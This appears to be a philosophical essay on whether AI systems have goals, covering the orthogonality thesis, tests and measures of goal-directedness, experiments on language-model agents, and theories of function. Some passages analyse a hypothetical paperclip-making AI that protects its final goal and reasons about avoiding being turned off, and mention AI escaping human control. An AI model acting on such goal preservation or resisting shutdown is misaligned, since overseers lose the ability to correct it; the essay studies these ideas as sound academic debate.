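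Bai is surely right that choosing well among pursuits takes intelligence. A person who solved every problem set by others but could never tell which problems mattered would lack something important. But it doesn't follow that everything intelligent must choose its own goals. A person needs some standard to choose one pursuit over another, and that standard also has a source, such as upbringing, evolution or an earlier choice that relied on another standard. People don't choose their most basic goals, so a strict enough version of the requirement would exclude them too. A looser version would require only that an agent be able to weigh its tasks against something it cares about more. This would exclude AlphaGo, but not necessarily a language-model agent that drops one part of a task because another part matters more to its user. Some philosophers would still object that only living things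 have purposes of their own.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Bai's view suggests that greater intelligence should bring better goals, but Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible.

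Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any end, so this skill doesn't favour one final goal over another. Leike and Hutter's variant of AIXI, for example, plans perfectly to minimise its reward. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

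David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every fact about what is good and remain unmoved. Bostrom welcomes this support for his thesis but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all future pain except pain on a future Tuesday, and thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent.

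The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a highly intelligent machine a particular goal would be easy in practice. *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower but more concrete version: if people can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating a hostile machine as likely merely because one is possible. The criticism is justified where people do this, since a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist does not show which ones engineers will produce.

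### Müller and Cannon's objection

The thesis is one of two premises in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both premises but argue that they can't be combined, because each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the ability to do virtually everything human minds can do, but better. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them. The thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed end.

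Müller and Cannon then ask whether either sense of intelligence, general or instrumental, could serve for both premises. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to ask whether making paperclips is worthwhile, and the claim that any goal is possible needs new support. If its intelligence is only instrumental, it is unclear why it would be dangerous. A program that plays Go superbly has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved AlphaGo could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not think that some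 things matter more than winning at Go.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider either thought, but that the question is which it would accept. Suppose a machine whose only goal is making paperclips wonders whether to devote itself to protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result. Switching would normally mean fewer, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom had similarly argued that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

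Häggström allows that an intelligent system might sometimes change its goal. A paperclip maker would agree to do so if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and offered a mountain of paperclips in return, but it would agree for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence, including reflection on goals, can be seen as instrumental, and that the argument for AI risk needs only this sense of intelligence.

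This reply removes most of the apparent arbitrariness, because the improved AlphaGo's goal determines which thoughts lead to action. It would think about being turned off because that affects its chances of winning, and it would dismiss the idea that other things matter more because that idea wouldn't help it win.

The reply assumes that only an agent's present goal can count as a reason for it. Häggström acknowledges that the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to follow. He doubts this, but admits that his defence is partly circular because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist, a machine could plan superbly without whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Müller and Cannon could fairly say that this machine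 would not be generally intelligent, but the disagreement would then be partly about the meaning of "intelligent". Defining the word cannot settle the question that matters for safety, which is whether a machine could become powerful enough to be dangerous without that faculty.

Häggström's paperclip maker also has one goal and knows exactly what it is. He suggests that people change their aims so readily because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. A language-model agent learns first from human writing and then from rewards on many tasks, so it may be closer to people in this respect than to the paperclip maker. If so, Häggström's argument gives less reason to expect its goals to stay fixed.

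## How to tell whether a system has a goal

Sutton, Bostrom and their critics argue about what machines with goals would be like, and mostly assume that we can tell which machines have them. That can be hard. Some people would say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, and others that it is only a switch. Researchers have proposed several tests for such cases, but the tests give different answers for the thermostat.

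### Correction by feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a test that looks only at what an object does. The idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The three sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

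- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with some other object or event. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but too fast for correction.
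- Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object allows for where the goal is going. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

The correction in the third division is negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo works this way. A clock doesn't, because its hands move in an orderly way but towards no final condition. A gun doesn't either, because someone can fire it at random. Scientists had distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback avoids this because the torpedo turns in response to signals it receives in the present.

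The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had used the thermostat in a very similar account in 1917, though it is not one of the paper's examples. A thermostat and its heater together are active, respond to their error and predict nothing, so they belong in the same class as the amoeba and the bacterium that swims towards food. The test does usefully distinguish a thermostat from a heater on a timer. The timed heater might keep a room just as warm on an ordinary day, but if someone opens a window, only the thermostat makes up for the lost heat.

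Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step of the 1943 paper's argument. The 1943 paper defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object behaves whenever things move around it. The paper also left "correlation" undefined, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some relation. But every process leaves its object in some relation to something. A firework that burns out above a church ends in a relation to the church, so an observer could call the church its goal. This objection seriously weakens the definition of "purposeful", but it weakens the definition of "teleological" much less, because nothing about the church corrects the firework's path.

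Taylor's other main objection, that people often pursue things that don't exist, is harder to answer. A prospector may dig for years in a hill that contains no gold, and the digging is purposeful even though there is no gold to send signals or be correlated with anything. Taylor held that behaviour is purposeful when it comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the prospector has both.

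In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* (*Philosophy of Science*, October 1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor that for purpose to be useful to science, observers must be able to recognise it from the act, whatever the object is made of. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical controls, rather than a human being, were steering.

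It makes no difference to the man on the road, since he should jump aside in either case. But the reply doesn't deal with the prospector. A better answer is to locate the goal in a setting inside the system. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a draughty house may never get the room above 20, yet the setting of 25 plainly explains why the heater stays on. This saves the idea of feedback, but it requires an observer to look inside the system to find its goal, which Rosenblueth and Wiener would not have wanted.

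### Usefulness to an observer

Daniel Dennett started instead from how an observer predicts a system. One can predict a chess program's moves from its electronics or its design, but it is usually far easier to suppose that it wants to win, knows the position on the board, and will make a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as something that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

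In 2016, Sutton held that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on the observer, a view he took from Dennett. According to Matuschak's notes, Sutton defined a goal-seeking system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Someone living in the house does better to think of the thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring. By this definition, Sutton's 2025 claim that language models have no goals would depend on whether describing them in terms of goals helps people predict them, and he didn't argue that it doesn't.

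Under this criterion, a system has a goal only if describing it that way helps to predict its behavior beyond what simpler facts already allow. This requirement answers the objection that the criterion makes having a goal a matter of taste. Dennett considered a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is already in the best place. The description gives the right prediction, but anyone who knows the lectern's weight could already make it. Describing a thermostat as having a goal adds very little, since a resident who knows "on when cold, off when warm" can already predict everything it does.

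In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the complaint more directly. A pattern is really there in some data if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of every detail. Whether such a description exists does not depend on anyone's taste, though observers may differ over how much inaccuracy they will accept for the sake of brevity. Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee the finger pressing the telephone buttons, but they would miss that a letter or a shout across the room would have placed the same order. That is a fact about the stockbroker and the market, whether or not any Martian notices it.

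List thinks that Dennett's criterion still leaves too much to the interpreter, and proposes treating success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition. Physicists similarly take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists. List adds that a lower-level description does not rule out a higher-level one. People still have reasons for voting as they do even though neurons carry out the process, and a program's goals, if it has any, do not disappear when an engineer prints out its code.

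The two views differ on Block's lookup table. Anyone talking to it could predict its replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and her wish to be agreeable. On Dennett's stated criterion, that success makes the table an intentional system, but for List it is only strong evidence, which could be overturned if someone opened the machine and found only stored conversations. List's view seems better for this purpose because it keeps the practical advantage of the stance and allows for discovering that one was wrong.

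### What the system would do if its actions had other effects

The feedback test and the intentional stance both describe how a system behaves in its normal surroundings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. To apply the test, an experimenter changes the results of an action, gives the system a chance to adapt, and checks whether its policy is different. The policy should change if the system was acting because of the results, and stay the same otherwise.

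Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers what happens if someone rewires the thermostat so that its "on" signal starts an air conditioner. The room cools below the target, the thermostat keeps sending the signal, and the room gets colder still. An agent that wanted a warm room would notice this and stop. The thermostat does not, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The rewiring also creates a problem for the feedback test. The thermostat itself is unchanged, but its errors now grow instead of shrinking, so its behaviour is no longer teleological in the 1943 sense. Feedback is therefore a property of the thermostat together with its surroundings.

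However, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that produced it as an agent, because this larger system does adapt. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, they consider a reinforcement learning training process an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't one, because nobody changes it after training.

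That verdict looks too harsh for a present-day language-model agent, whose weights also stay fixed while it works. If someone secretly swapped the commands for copying and deleting files on its computer, the agent would probably notice a missing file in the next directory listing, investigate, and use the other command from then on. It chooses actions using the whole history of the task, so it can adapt during the task without changing its weights. A single bacterium is closer to the thermostat. If a rising concentration of sugar came to signal poison, the bacterium would keep swimming towards the sugar, though selection might reverse the habit in its descendants.

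The definition leaves open how long a system gets to adapt and where the system ends, so whoever applies it has to decide both. A hotel guest who doesn't know that the hot and cold taps are swapped gets scalded once before learning, and nobody would conclude that the guest has no goals. A test that required instant adaptation would therefore exclude people. With no time limit, changes made by evolution or by the thermostat's designers would count as the system's adaptation.

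### Putting a number on it

Goal-directedness seems to come in degrees, although the answers so far are mostly yes or no. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between Dennett's stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer watches the system's behaviour and uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each kind of description is. Orseau and colleagues tested this method on the paths of an object in a small grid world.

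In a simplified case, an animal passes ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and ends at some food. If it is a device that follows a fixed list of turns, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, so the chance of this route is 1 in 1,024. If it is an agent that heads straight for one of 16 places, the chance is 1 in 16. An observer who first thought the two descriptions equally likely should now favour the agent by 64 to 1.

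The thermostat has two readings (cold and warm) and two outputs (on and off), so it could follow any of four rules. Four simple goals would each produce one of those rules: keep the temperature steady, drive it to extremes, burn fuel, or save fuel. The chance of the observed behaviour is 1 in 4 whether we assume a rule or a goal, so watching the thermostat gives no reason to prefer describing it as an agent. As with the lectern, mentioning a goal does not shorten the description. The result depends on the starting probabilities and on which rules and goals the observer considers, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

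MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a particular utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision it is the largest value, over all settings of β, of

E[ log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n) ].

- s is the situation in which the system chooses, a is the option that it actually takes, and n is the number of options.
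- π_β(a | s) is the probability of a under an imaginary chooser that wants the outcome in question. It is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the utility to be expected from a.
- β (the Greek letter beta) is how strongly the chooser prefers better options. At zero it picks at random, and as β grows it becomes certain to take the best one.
- 1/n is the probability of a under random choice.
- E is the average over the situations that the system meets and the choices that it makes in them.

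The score measures, in bits, how much better the supposed goal predicts behaviour than guessing does. For example, a mouse at a fork may find cheese one way (utility 1) and nothing the other way (utility 0). If the mouse turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best setting is β ≈ 1.39, which makes the imaginary chooser do the same. Each turn towards the cheese then gains log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or about 0.68 bits over guessing, and each turn away loses about 1.32. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that turns at random scores zero.

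A working thermostat also chooses between two options and always takes the one that brings the room closer to its target, so it scores one bit, the most it can get. It does so even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. More options leave more to predict, so a chess player who always finds the single best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits a move. The measure can therefore rank a chess program far above a thermostat, while the thermostat still counts as having a goal.

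The rewired thermostat always takes the option that makes the room colder, but it still scores a full bit because β is allowed to be negative. The score measures how tightly the thermostat's choices are tied to the temperature, and only the sign of β shows that they now work against the target.

The result depends heavily on which utility functions the observer may try. If any function is allowed, the observer can always find one that gives the highest value to whatever the system did, and almost any regular behaviour then looks perfectly goal-directed, as with Taylor's firework. The measure is meaningful only if the observer names the candidate goals in advance, or at least keeps the list short.

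Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure on strange cases. In one, the mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so all its routes have the same utility and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. They suggest that the definition counts such a mouse as directed towards things it can't influence. The formula doesn't support this, because when every option has equal utility, the imaginary chooser picks at random whatever β is, and the score is zero. They acknowledge the zero, but point out that it is also the highest score any mouse in that grid could get. That is a fair point, and it raises the prospector's problem again. A zero in an empty grid means that the test could not have detected a goal, so it would be a mistake to report that the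 mouse had none.

### Experiments on language models

A further complication in applying such measures to language models is that a definition may combine having a goal with being good at reaching it. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), for example, describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. But a model may fail at a task because it lacks either the goal or the ability, just as a student may fail an examination through lack of effort or knowledge.

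In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability. Their tasks required models to gather information, think hard and carry out plans. They first measured each model's abilities on smaller subtasks. From these results they estimated the score it would get on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared that with its actual score. Suppose that random choices would earn 20 points, that a model's abilities should earn it 80, and that it earns 65. It has then gained 45 of the 60 points that its abilities should add to the random score, or three-quarters.

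The models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and encouraging prompts changed this only moderately. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not just the difficulty of the task. But the method measures commitment to a goal the experimenters assigned, so a model that was pursuing a different goal very effectively would look unmotivated.

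Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small downloadable model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 random grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

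The system made an optimal move about 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids and was right two-thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, as one would expect if the system was guided by the goal's position and not by a habit such as drifting to the right.

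When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The behaviour fits both a single goal with a distraction and two competing goals.

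To find out how the model represented its surroundings, the researchers trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The map it recovered showed little detail about walls, but it usually placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of their true locations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. A model that takes a wrong turn because its map is wrong may still be heading for the goal.

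That figure probably overstates the case somewhat. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are good, so some mistakes would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real grid better than the recovered one, so the probe missed information that the model was using. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They have found a map in the model that correlates with its behaviour, but they haven't established that the model uses it to choose moves.

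The model's internal activity also changed after it had reasoned in writing about its next step. The probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a different probe's success at reading the next move rose from about 42 to 66 per cent. Probe results therefore depend partly on whether the activity is measured before or after the model reasons.

### Whether the goal is in the system or the observer

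Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score expresses how well a formal model fits a system, and the goals belong to the model. Their strongest argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it may want to keep the food from another mouse. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by putting out different food, but there is no end to the possible descriptions, so no set of experiments can cover them all.

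The same is true of people. A woman who orders coffee may want that brand, something hot, or an excuse to sit down, and she may not know which. Her friends still learn something definite when they find out that she wants a drink and not a taxi. A measure can be useful even if it distinguishes only the descriptions of a goal that matter for some purpose, and the experimenter can state which ones it distinguished. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to infer a hidden goal.

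Goals are also harder to identify when agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Measures designed for an agent acting alone may therefore fail for AI agents that deal with people and with each other.

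Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a system can reach a goal without representing it. They cite a study in which mice learned the general structure of a task and tracked their progress through it without needing an explicit representation of the goal. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This is a weak test, because the networks only sorted data points and took no actions toward a goal. Arghal and colleagues did recover roughly where a model's goal was by examining the model's activity while it was working.

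Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a milder conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They consider four properties that philosophers have thought essential to agency: being a distinct individual, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting. They argue that each can be judged only relative to a frame of reference, which includes a decision about where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a goal. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Once people agree on the frame, they can be right or wrong about the speed.

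Kenton and colleagues reach different verdicts on the thermostat depending on what they count as part of the system. The thermostat alone would not adapt if the heater were reversed, but the thermostat and its designers together would. The same question arises for a language model, because the system could be a file of fixed weights, the running program with its tools and notes, or the company that will retrain it. People who disagree about whether the model has a goal may therefore be talking about different systems.

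## Teleological explanation and where a machine's purposes come from

Observers can agree about which outcome a system tends towards and still disagree about whose purpose that outcome is. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody in the house wants it at that temperature, whereas a bacterium swims towards sugar whether or not anybody wants it to. Some philosophers think this difference prevents machines from being intelligent, however well they perform. Whether these philosophers are right depends partly on what it takes for anything to have a purpose.

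### What a heart is for

Philosophers call an explanation teleological if it mentions what something is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and both effects have causal explanations. The contracting muscle pushes blood out, and the closing valves make the sound. But only pumping is the heart's purpose, even though doctors find the noise useful. A teleological explanation identifies pumping as the reason animals have hearts. It also provides a standard for judging a heart, which is healthy if it moves blood and failing if it doesn't, whether or not it makes noise. A list of causes and effects doesn't include such a standard.

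The feedback account of 1943 explained self-correcting behaviour without backwards causation, but it doesn't explain what a particular organ is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers usually want a theory of function to explain why a part is there, allow for parts that malfunction, and distinguish functions from incidental uses, such as a nose holding up glasses.

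### Purposes inside and outside a thing

Aristotle used the term "final cause" for what a thing is for. An acorn grows into an oak through a principle of change within it, and the grown oak is the final cause of that change. Plato had instead compared living things to the work of a divine craftsman, whose purposes lay outside them. The same contrast separates intrinsic purpose, which a system has in its own right, from extrinsic purpose, which a designer or user gives it.

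Immanuel Kant developed the contrast in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In a watch, one wheel turns another, and each is there for the sake of the rest. But no wheel makes another wheel, and a watch cannot replace a lost part or produce a second watch. Any explanation of why it has these parts has to mention the watchmaker's plan. The parts of an organism, by contrast, produce and maintain one another, as when a tree's leaves feed the tree that grows them.

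Kant thought that people cannot help seeing purposes in organisms, but that these purposes are only apparent, a result of the limits of human understanding. His view therefore offers less support than it seems to for the claim that organisms have real purposes and machines do not.

### Functions from selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, so hearts are there because they pump. The noise hearts make had no such effect, so it is not their function. Past pumping explains present hearts, so Wright's formula needs no backwards causation. The formula also covers a watch spring, which is there because a watchmaker knew it would drive the wheels.

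But the formula also counts some effects that aren't functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose rubber hose springs a leak and releases chlorine gas, which knocks the scientist out before the scientist can mend the hose. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, but nobody would call releasing gas the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan and others avoid this by requiring a history of selection. On their view, a heart is for pumping because it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped blood. The leak has no such ancestry. A heart with a hole in it is still for pumping, even though it pumps badly, because it shares that ancestry. One objection is that William Harvey knew what hearts are for more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. Millikan answered that she was defining a theoretical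 term for biology (an explication, in Carnap's terms), not reporting what people mean by "function".

Robert Cummins defined a part's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of why the part is there. Pistons and the parts of any working computer program have functions in this sense. But under this definition, a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping, and a part can have the function of contributing to a disease. Cummins's account helps explain how a machine operates, but not whose purposes the machine serves, because it sets no standard that a part could fail to meet.

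### What training does to a network

The selection account fits a trained neural network surprisingly well, as one can see by following the training step by step:

- Developers fill the network with random weights. At this stage no part of it is for anything.
- The network receives an example and produces an output, and a separate procedure measures the error.
- The procedure calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
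- It repeats this for a vast number of examples.

A simple network has one weight, w, which is also its output, and the right answer is 1. If w starts at 0.2, the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and its slope is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.16 to 0.36, and the error falls to 0.41. After many such steps, w is very close to 1 because that value makes the error small.

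In a large network, a group of weights may come to track whether a bracket in computer code is still open. The group exists because tracking brackets reduced the error, so on Wright's formula tracking brackets is its function. The weights also warm the chip the network runs on, but that effect did not shape them, just as thumping did not shape the heart.

Training differs from natural selection in that there is usually one network rather than a population, nothing reproduces, and a calculation steers each change, whereas mutations are undirected. Defenders of the selection account generally allow for such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes functions as coming from natural selection "or by some other similar process". Justin Garson, for example, includes cases in which some parts last longer than others within a single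 lifetime because of what they do, as may happen when a brain learns, and training meets that standard too.

Neural networks can produce a counterexample similar to the leaky hose. In many designs, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If its weights drift so far that the sum is negative for every example, the slope for those weights is also zero, and training may never change them again. The unit then stays as it is because it outputs zero, so Wright's formula absurdly implies that outputting zero is its function. The selection account avoids this conclusion because the unit did not last by being useful.

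### What a network's states are about

If parts of a network have functions, some of them might have the function of representing things, which would help with an old problem about machines and meaning. Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since each entry would lead only to more unknown symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same question about language models, which work on vectors (lists of numbers) derived from text. Can anything inside such a model be about uranium, or do only readers connect the model's output with uranium?

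Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions, which they restated in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog. First, the state must carry information about the thing, even if only through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information helped.

Language models can meet the condition about information because they are trained on text by people who have dealt with the world. Similarly, people who have never been near enriched uranium can think about it because others have told them about it. For the condition about selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. People rank the model's answers for truthfulness, among other things. A second model learns to predict their rankings,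 and its predictions serve as rewards. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process, so an error counts as a failure to do what those states are for.

They think predicting the next word does not normally provide such a standard, because success depends only on the text. They make a tentative exception for narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces may be the best way to predict the next move. They also deny that a camera or a body is enough. If engineers attach a language model to a robot but never adjust the model according to whether the robot succeeds, the robot's movements do not ground the model's words.

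Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this link to things in the world is what matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. The claim about truthfulness is one weak point. Raters reward answers that look true to them, so if a model does well by sharing their mistakes, training may preserve states for pleasing raters and not for tracking facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation can often be wrong and still have its function, as when a nervous animal flees from predators that aren't there. But the animal's alarm spread because there sometimes was a predator. It is less clear that training with raters preserves a model's states because its answers are true. Training on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that has to run, gives a closer connection to fact.

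Even if the account succeeds, it is easy to satisfy. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms, and designers chose the strip because its bending carries information about temperature. If their choice counts as selection, the strip is about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything or have minds. Their argument, if sound, removes one reason for denying that language models are intelligent, but it doesn't show that they are.

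### The trainer's functions or the network's

In a comment on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller whose settings an engineer has tuned. In both cases a human judges what counts as success. If so, the model's functions may belong to its trainer, as the purpose of a watch belongs to the watchmaker.

This is right about the standard but not about the parts. A watchmaker puts in a spring to drive the wheels, but nobody puts in a group of weights to track brackets, and engineers may discover it years later or never. Breeding is a closer comparison. Greyhounds have large hearts because people bred from dogs that won races, yet a greyhound's heart is still for pumping that greyhound's blood. But the dog also has a life of its own, which its heart sustains whether or not anyone races it, while the bracket tracker serves only to reduce an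 error that somebody decided to measure. Training therefore gives a network functions that nobody designed, and these serve an end that people chose for it.

To test whether the history matters, suppose someone fills a network with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a working language model exactly. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case in which lightning in a swamp accidentally produces an exact double of a person. On the selection account, no part of the randomly filled network has a function, and none of its states is about anything. Yet it would repair a faulty program just as well as the model it matches. Millikan accepts the corresponding result for people and holds that an accidental double would have no beliefs or hopes.

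Her position is easier to accept for functions than for intelligence. The claim that nothing in the lucky network is there for a reason only describes how the network arose. It is much harder to defend calling the network unintelligent and its twin intelligent when every step of their processing is identical. Block, who thinks that processing matters as well as behaviour, would have no reason to judge them differently. Chollet might, since his definition concerns how a system acquires its skills, but the two networks would acquire new skills equally well from then on. A history of selection therefore seems to explain how a system came to have intelligent parts, but not to be a condition of its being intelligent.

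The lucky network would soon gain functions if people kept copies of it because it worked. Later copies of its parts would then be there because of what they do. An ordinary copy of a trained model does not raise the problem, since people made it because the original worked.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Other philosophers define a part's function by what it does for the system now, rather than by its ancestry. On the organisational account, a part's function is whatever it does that helps maintain the whole system, which in turn maintains the part. Circulating oxygen is a function of the heart because it sustains the body, including the heart's own muscle, whereas the heart's noise is not a function because it doesn't help sustain the body. This account takes up Kant's description of organisms and treats the purposes as real. It also draws on autopoiesis, or self-production, an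 idea Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to describe living things.

On such an account, a computer program seems to have no functions of its own. The philosopher Evan Thompson argues that nothing matters to an AI because its actions do not constitute it. A bacterium consists of the activities of feeding, repairing and rebuilding itself, which its behaviour supports, and it soon ceases to exist if they stop. A language model, by contrast, remains the same file after giving a terrible answer. Thompson's point would apply even to a robot that recharged itself whenever its battery ran low, because charging keeps the robot running but does not make its motors or circuits. Some would add the separate claim that things matter only to a being that can feel.

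*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this argument. In a cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. A membrane full of transport proteins maintains those conditions, and metabolism produces both the membrane and its proteins. Every process depends on the others, and together they keep the cell alive. Candle flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves for a while by using up energy, but they do not build parts that direct that energy.

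Jaeger infers that every organism has its own goal, to go on existing, and that "nobody told it to do so". Bacteria have this goal even though they have no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, however indirectly, because people supply its instructions, its data and its measure of success. Jaeger adds that engineers keep software separate from hardware so that a program can run on any suitable machine. A cell has no such division, because the molecules that read its DNA are products of that reading.

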